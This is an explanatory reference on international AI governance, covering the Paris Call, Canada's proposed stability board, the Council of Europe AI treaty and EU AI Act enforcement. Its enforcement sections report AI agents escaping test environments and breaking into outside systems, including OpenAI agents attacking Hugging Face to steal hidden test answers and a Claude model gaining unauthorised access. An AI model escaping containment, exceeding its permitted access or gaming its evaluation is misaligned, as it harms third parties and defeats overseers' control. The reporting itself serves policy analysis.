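The strongest wording concerns standards. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with oversight from those authorities and independent evaluation. This adds little in countries where a standard is already law, because companies have to follow it anyway, or where no authority has set or recognised one, because there is nothing to comply with. It could make a difference where an authority endorses a voluntary standard, because a company that signed would find it awkward to ignore that standard.

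Governments are more cautious about liability. They recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but none promises to pass such a law.

Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This support should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets few outsiders test its models could carry on as before.

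The promise to build shutdown mechanisms has fewer qualifications. Developers should be able to restrict, pause or shut down a model, even during training or internal use. Including internal use matters because a powerful model can do damage before a company releases it.

The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control. If a company publishes the weights of an open model and a criminal downloads them, the company can stop running its own copy but cannot shut down the criminal's. The criminal can also alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. Developers acknowledge that this risk needs to be addressed, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, and they do not say how to do both. The question directly concerns several signatories, since Mistral and Black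 Forest Labs publish open models and Hugging Face hosts them.

#### Incident alerts and whistleblowers

Governments, researchers and developers say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. They are less firm about the practical steps, and only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

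A shared classification would matter because governments could otherwise treat the same kind of event differently. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment but did no damage, one government might call this a serious incident and warn its partners, while another might record it as a technical fault and tell nobody. The declaration recognises the value of reporting "precursor signals" of serious harm, which would include such an escape, but each signatory still decides what to pass on.

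The promise to whistleblowers is the easiest to check. Governments commit to offer channels through which employees and others with reasonable grounds can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Each government can set up a channel without waiting for the others, and anyone can see whether it exists. Protecting the people who use it is harder and may require new employment law. The declaration sets no deadline for any of its promises.

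The published versions also differ by one word. The Dutch and Élysée versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits it. No version specifies who would verify what.

### The missing limits

The French group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak, according to Stanciuc, who notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text does not mention thresholds, although the companies in Seoul had promised to set their own and the September call proposed that states meet when models cross them. The shutdown promise also lacks a threshold, so a company could build the mechanism, find that its model had become dangerous and leave it running without breaking the promise it made in Paris. Companies that also signed in Seoul would still have to answer for their promise there.

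Macron put more trust in voluntary action, writing on the day of the meeting that each participant's commitment would guarantee safety. Some safety groups were also willing to support the text, including SaferAI, which had rated most companies' safety frameworks poorly a year earlier.

Starting with evaluation is reasonable because governments can't enforce a common limit until they measure models in the same way, and the first joint tests showed how easily two institutes could get different scores from the same model. But ministers already set out to develop thresholds in 2024 and failed. The new framework needs someone to draft it, and the Paris Call creates no secretariat and schedules no further meeting.

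### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants to fill this gap with a permanent body called the Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international organisation for AI safety with his G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney had raised the idea with other leaders shortly before (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In November, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and named dangers to the economy, biological safety, democracy and human dignity (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). The board still did not exist on 3 December, when Solomon said something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent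 (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 in response to the crisis that Carney mentioned in June. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, including the US and China. They look for dangers that could spread between countries, agree on standards, apply them through their own national laws and review one another's progress. The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

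Each year the Financial Stability Board also publishes a list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. A similar AI board could identify the models that would do the most harm if they failed or were misused, and agree on the tests and safeguards they need. National authorities would enforce these measures. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, such a board would rank low on legal obligation and fairly high on precision.

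The financial board can rely on soft standards because its members' regulators already have legal power over banks. Few AI safety institutes have comparable power over AI companies, so in most countries a new board's standards would depend on the companies' goodwill. A board also might not have prevented the shutdown that alarmed Carney. The US could still cut off a model by national order unless it agreed to consult its partners first.

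Even so, some people who want stricter rules support the idea. In November, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain asked the EU's leaders to back the Canadian board, in an open letter joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They also argued that the EU should be able to verify what companies claim about their computing power and test results, because its strictest rules rely on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An international board would have the same difficulty verifying companies' claims, on a larger scale.

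### The EU's pact and the UK's G20

The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had contributed. The EU hopes that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. It warns that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

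Von der Leyen saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global governance, but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the matter in the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

Congress can give the EU only limited help, at least at first, because only the president can negotiate treaties. Congress could instead pass a law that gives an American agency the power to test frontier models, though Trump could veto it. Such a law would make it much easier for the US to join a pact later.

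The UK will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to put international AI standards on its agenda, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because the US, China and the EU all belong to it. The G20 also set up the Financial Stability Board, at its 2009 London summit, so the British and Canadian plans could easily merge. Three days after the Paris meeting, the UK and Norway agreed to explore how their initiatives could support cooperation in international bodies and on standards, according to the Cabinet Office.

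The G20 works by consensus, however, so the US or China could block a standard or weaken it until it required as little as the group's 2019 AI principles.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Ten days after the Paris Call, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had set out opposing views at talks in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and called for cooperation on safety.

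Trump's position fits his earlier worry that a testing policy at home could make the US lose its lead. American companies also have the most to lose from a common limit, since they would probably reach it first. His administration accepts some oversight, as its voluntary testing agreements and the order to Anthropic show, but objects mainly to other governments having a say.

China has less to lose from Xi's appeal. A limit on the most capable models would slow the leading American developers before it affected most Chinese ones, and the appeal for cooperation supports China's claim to leadership through its new organisation in Shanghai. The concern may still be sincere, because an AI-assisted cyberattack or a runaway model would harm China like any other country. But "under human control" is an easy phrase to endorse, and China did not sign the September call, which uses almost the same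 words.

Verification would be a better test of both governments. Xi would have to let foreigners check what Chinese laboratories are building, and Trump would have to accept the same in California. Neither has offered this, so shared testing methods and warnings about serious incidents are more realistic aims for the G20 in 2027 than a limit on what companies may build.

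## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. Its members include all 27 EU countries and others such as the UK, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. On 5 September 2024 it opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the US and the UK signed it that day.

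The Framework Convention contains duties about AI itself, while China's WAICO agreement mainly sets up an organisation. The Council of Europe calls the Convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It does not bind anyone yet, because it needs five ratifications to enter into force and only the EU has ratified it.

### How the US stayed in the talks

Formal negotiations began in 2022 between the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the US, Canada, Japan and Israel. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed people familiar with the process and concluded in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the Commission and the US dominated the negotiations. The EU had not finished the AI Act and did not want the treaty to conflict with it, so the Commission slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a mandate in November 2022.

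The first public draft, from June 2022, was much stricter than the final text. Stoyanova (2025) compares the versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The early drafts covered companies directly and gave people specific rights, such as human review of decisions. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed both. It is hard to establish who asked for what, because the drafting sessions were confidential and the Council of Europe still does not publish the states' positions.

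Some positions leaked, however. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) describes a US proposal for the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include its companies. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the EU preferred to include companies unless a state opted out. The talks stalled in January 2024. The US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

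The final text requires every state to address the risks from private companies but lets each one choose how. The EU accepted this partly because the US might otherwise have left the talks, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. The concession made little difference within the EU, where the AI Act would apply anyway. Hoxtell adds that the Commission and several member states, including Germany and France, considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. The American negotiators did not want to act before Congress, which was still debating whether to regulate AI companies.

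### What a state has to do

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. It sets out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

For most of these principles, each state must "adopt or maintain measures", so a country with good existing laws may not need new ones. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), an official commentary, accepts guidance and other non-binding steps as possible measures. It also states that the treaty creates no new human rights but applies existing ones to AI. The wording is weakest on safe innovation, where states are "called upon" to enable supervised test environments.

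The treaty is more specific about remedies and risk:

| Subject | What each state must do | How the text limits the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Information and complaints | Make sure people can learn enough to contest a decision based on AI, and can complain to an authority | Applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights |
| Notice | Seek to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system and not a human | "As appropriate for the context" |
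| Risk management | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Requires testing before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Bans | Assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban | Each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights |
| National oversight | Give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance | Each state chooses the bodies |

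Suppose a city uses AI to help decide who gets housing support and turns down a family. The family should be able to find out enough about the system's role to challenge the decision. But the state judges whether the effect on the family's rights is "significant" and whether the system "substantially informed" the decision. A state that interprets either term narrowly could avoid the duty in many cases.

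### A harmful chatbot in two countries

When they sign or ratify the treaty, states must declare how they will deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations made so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

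In a hypothetical case, the treaty is in force in both countries, and a private company offers a companion chatbot there. The chatbot persuades a vulnerable user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the user becomes seriously ill.

Norway would need measures covering all the duties in the table. The company would have to assess and reduce such risks, and users would normally have to be told that they were talking to a machine. If the harm significantly affected human rights, the user would also need access to relevant information and a way to complain to an authority.

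Ukraine would still have to address the risk, but it could do so with official guidance or a voluntary code for chatbot companies. The user might then have no special right to information about the chatbot and have to rely on ordinary consumer or liability law. But if a public health service had commissioned the chatbot, the full set of duties would apply in Ukraine too.

The user could not sue the company under the treaty itself in either country, because the treaty's duties fall on states. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since even a state that applies the whole treaty to companies has wide discretion over its methods. The main difference is that Norway would have to account for each duty separately, while Ukraine would only have to show that its approach fits the treaty's general purpose. Hoxtell slightly overstates the compromise in describing it as exempting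 most private sector activity, because a state that did nothing about private companies would break the treaty under either option.

### The exemptions for security, defence and research

The other major compromise is that a state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, but the treaty gives no outside body the power to check whether a state has used the exemption honestly.

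The Council of Europe's commentary is meant to keep the exemption narrow. The treaty still covers ordinary police work and the civilian use of systems that also have security uses. Police using face recognition to find a burglar would have to follow the treaty's rules, but an intelligence service using the same software against foreign spies would not. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

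Research and development is also exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a company releases the system, the treaty can apply to how the company designed and developed it.

### A conference without a court

The treaty sets up a Conference of the Parties, where governments that have joined will discuss how the treaty is working, recommend interpretations and consider additions. The Conference's recommendations are not binding. It has no fixed schedule and meets when the Council of Europe's Secretary General considers it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks it to. Each state must report on what it has done within two years of joining the treaty and periodically after that.

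If two states disagree about the treaty, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The treaty sets up no court to rule on breaches and does not provide for fines. A state can leave at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect after three to four months.

People in the 46 member states can still take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights for violating the older human rights convention. Stoyanova points out that the court regularly draws on other treaties to interpret that convention, so its judgments could give a vague phrase such as "adequate transparency" a more exact meaning. That would not help people in the US, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

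On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the treaty therefore imposes real legal obligations once it is in force, but it is low in precision and delegates very little authority. A government would probably face the strongest outside pressure from its own national oversight body, if it gave that body enough independence and money.

### One ratification out of five

By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the countries are members of the Council of Europe. Albania was the most recent of these to sign, in June. The other five countries are the US, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

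A three-month waiting period starts once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified the treaty. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. The EU counts only towards the five, because it is not a Council of Europe member. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. If the last of these came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

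The EU negotiated and joined the treaty on behalf of its 27 member countries because the treaty overlaps with common EU rules. None of them has signed in its own name. The Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude the treaty (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In its declaration, the EU committed to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies by enforcing the AI Act.

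Countries outside the EU can fulfil the treaty without copying any of the AI Act's detailed rules, and those that choose "other measures" for companies can do much less. Von der Leyen was therefore too optimistic when she wrote, as the treaty opened for signature, that the Act was "going global" (Agence Europe, *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*).

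The American signature has little legal effect. Until the US ratifies, it should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it has no duty to assess risks, provide remedies or submit reports. It also has not declared how it would treat private companies under the treaty. Ratification would need the Senate's approval. Before the signing, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* expressed doubt that senators would accept any new major human rights treaty. A president can also announce that the US does not intend to ratify, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty on the International Criminal Court.

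Even if the US ratified the treaty, it might not bind every level of American government. The treaty lets countries with federal systems join on terms that respect the division of power between the central government and the states. The US federal government would then have to recommend some of the rules to states like California, but would not have to impose them. The UK, which does not have this option, has not ratified the treaty either.

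### Binding but vague

Civil society groups warned during the talks that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, a research and advocacy group. Karine Caunes of CAIDP said the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which she said have the greatest impact (CAIDP).

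The vagueness was partly deliberate. Stoyanova traces it to a 2020 feasibility study, which considered a framework convention because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could hold back innovation. The preamble allows for supplementary agreements on specific issues. Stoyanova also argues that general duties are not necessarily weaker, because they must be read together with human rights law. Hoxtell sees the flexible wording as a strength, since it can accommodate new kinds of AI.

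Framework treaties sometimes gain detail later. The 1985 convention to protect the ozone layer contained few concrete duties, but governments added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities has no protocol, but a committee of independent experts has given its general rules more substance by reviewing how each country applies them. The AI treaty creates no such committee, although its conference can propose ways to bring in experts. Amendments need every party's acceptance, so a separate protocol among willing states would be easier.

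For now the critics have the stronger case. The negotiators made the treaty less precise to attract more members, but so far countries have only signed it. Those that insisted on looser rules for companies have not ratified it, and the conference cannot begin its work until the treaty enters into force.

### Very little on frontier models

The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its commentary lists the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration among the texts the drafters considered, but the treaty itself does not mention frontier models, general-purpose models or loss of control, and it sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Its general duty to manage risks could cover a model that made attacks on hospitals easier, because such attacks would affect patients' rights. A state would still have to decide for itself what tests to require.

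The research exemption also weakens the treaty here, because some of the most serious dangers could arise before a model is available for use. The non-binding Paris Call goes further by asking developers to build shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use.

The treaty contains one duty that could help with frontier risks. Its parties must, "as appropriate", exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research or in private companies. The commentary's passage on human oversight of decisions that affect human rights is also relevant to the problem of control. It states that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. The passage helps to interpret the treaty but creates no duty of its own.

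## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can make a company take a frontier model off the market, a power that no other agreement in this reference gives anyone. A company that offers a frontier model in the EU must test it, reduce its severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission has already asked detailed questions of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

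The Act also bans some uses of AI, requires labels on AI-generated content and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those rules depend on what people use AI for, while the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself.

### How a European law reaches American companies

The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it built the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for example through an app, a download or a cloud service. A company that trains a model in California and sells access to a bank in Madrid must therefore follow the Act, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before the launch. It could avoid the duties by keeping the model out of the EU, but it would lose a market of about 450 million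 people.

In the Commission's view, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that did not release its best model but used it to run a European service might therefore have to comply with the Act.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually do not have these duties, because they become responsible for it as a provider only if their changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

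### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

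Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: 6, the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is roughly how many operations the computer performs for each parameter and token. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

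The threshold is about 130 times higher than this. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would need 9 × 10^24, which is just below.

In another of PPC Land's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 24 days.

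A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore add a smaller model to the group, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must also change the threshold when technical progress requires it.

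### What developers must do

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties for these models. A company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
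- protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks. Developers of open models have the same four duties if their models pose systemic risk, but the Act exempts smaller open models from some paperwork.

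The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much, a question that governments left open after Seoul. It also doesn't require approval before release, so a company that has notified the Commission can launch its model right away. Words such as "adequate" leave a lot to interpretation, but the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice can define them more precisely case by case, as they did with Europe's early competition rules.

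### The Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into practical steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to:

- write a safety framework that defines which risks it will accept
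- go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- let qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions
- give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release

Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul, and each company still sets its own limits. The main difference is that a regulator receives the framework and the report and can ask questions about them.

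Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". Signing does not prove compliance either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has met its duties. Signing does give a company a clearer route to compliance and possibly a smaller fine, since the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets one. The AI Office also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith.

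Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta and xAI have also never filed a report under the Hiroshima Process, where there is no penalty for staying out. In the EU, Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

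### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission acts through the AI Office and can take progressively stronger measures. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What limits or backs up the power |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask for documents and information | It can fine a company that refuses or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
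| Evaluation | Get access to a model and test it | It can fine a company that denies access |
| Dialogue | Discuss remedies and make a company's offers binding | It can then close the case |
| Measures | Tell a company to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It must consider the measure necessary and appropriate, and can fine a company that ignores it |
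| Fine | Demand up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must hear the company first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission can also fine companies for negligent breaches, so it does not have to prove intent.

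The AI Office also accepts confidential reports from people who work with AI developers and from companies that build products on their models. These reports could be particularly useful because outsiders can see very little of a company's security and testing, as the White House commitments showed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's new powers began, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident helped prompt the Commission's questions.

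The Next Web reported that the agents did this to steal the hidden answers to their own test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR's account of their motive is more reliable because it examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

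Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in a broader inquiry. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the developers it asked, and it did not ask some others with which it had already been in close contact.

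The focus on the break-ins became public in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. That day the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

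OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office has the legal power to ask again, and a company that gives an incomplete answer risks a fine. Under the Hiroshima Process, by contrast, the OECD publishes a complete report even if its answers are vague.

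In November the Commission did ask for more information, as Uuk notes, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing separate formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has not announced any fine or restriction in either case.

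### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may have a good defence, because both sets of break-ins happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that a separate article also places such models outside the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory.

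There are two main arguments on the other side. First, the exemption covers a model only before its release, so it would be hard to apply if the agents ran on a model the company already sold in the EU. Second, developers must assess risks that come from a model's "development" as well as its use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

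The Commission's case is stronger for a model already on sale than for a prototype that no customer could use. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. If the companies' interpretation prevails, the Act could cover an attack on a hospital by a customer's agent but not one by the same kind of agent in a developer's test environment.

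### Own statements and a small staff

Enforcement depends heavily on what companies tell the AI Office. A developer calculates how many operations it used to train its model, runs most of the tests and describes its own security. The Commission can punish a false answer only if it discovers that the answer is false. It can test a model for dangerous abilities itself, but the number of training operations is harder to check because much of the evidence is in the company's own records and data centres.

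The AI Office has few experts to check such claims. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement, which may leave out the safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense because a model used by millions of people can do far more damage than a minor one, and a thorough investigation could occupy much of a small team. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

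### The rules the EU postponed

The EU has delayed parts of the Act even though it is binding. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include the rules for AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed some duties because, according to the amending law, the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities that should supervise those companies were late. It did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and it made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

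The postponement still shows that legislators can loosen a statute if it proves too difficult or unpopular. But they have to do so through a public vote and a published text, whereas the Trade and Technology Council simply stopped meeting.

### Does the law hold back innovation?

The American objection to laws like the AI Act, as Vice-President Vance put it in Paris in 2025, is that they slow companies down and protect the largest ones. The Trump administration also sees European enforcement as a way to take money from American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

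The EU replies that clear rules help companies. Virkkunen said legal certainty lets developers "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness. As enforcement began, she called it a step towards AI that "people and businesses can understand and trust" (Fortune, 2026). The Council of the EU also hopes the Act could set a global standard, as the EU's data protection law did.

The EU has conceded part of the American case. In the law that postponed the high-risk rules, it acknowledged that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The objection is weaker for frontier models, because the strictest duties fall on a few developers with very large computing budgets. Most of these developers had already promised in Seoul to do much of what the Act requires. A start-up that builds an app on their models has none of the four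 extra duties.

Neither side has much evidence yet, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The threat of American retaliation could also make the Commission reluctant to use them, especially as both companies it is questioning are American.

### Congress and California

The US has no federal law like the AI Act. Members of Congress have made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

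- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

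The proposals to require approval or place evaluators inside companies go further than the EU's rules. But bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and the president could veto any that pass.

California already requires safety frameworks from the largest developers under a state law, SB 53. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 is therefore clearer than the AI Act on internal use.

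California's law has much smaller penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and does not let the state withdraw a model. California can also use other laws against AI companies. On 16 November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

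## What binding and non-binding agreements achieve

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that no declaration provides, but they are too recent for anyone to know whether they make AI safer. Governments have much more experience with agreements on trade, banking, health and the environment. That record offers only limited evidence that agreements work better because they are binding. Treaties have tended to work where breaking the rules had serious consequences or keeping them was in the members' own interest, and some non-binding rules have worked for the same reasons.

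### The case for each form

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) collects the standard arguments for non-binding agreements, many of which come from a 2000 article by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. These agreements are quicker to negotiate, intrude less on national sovereignty and leave room to learn. Governments may also promise more when they do not have to fear a lawsuit.

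The AI cases support the argument that non-binding agreements are faster to write and revise. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code in five months, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty took about two years to negotiate and is still not in force. The OECD replaced its reporting questionnaire after 15 months without seeking approval from any parliament. Companies can also join a non-binding text directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris, but they cannot become parties to the treaty.

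Agreements with looser terms tend to attract more members. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, countries were less likely to ratify those with specific obligations. The evidence is mixed on whether monitoring and enforcement also deter countries from ratifying. However, only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's very flexible AI treaty, so loose terms alone are not enough to attract members.

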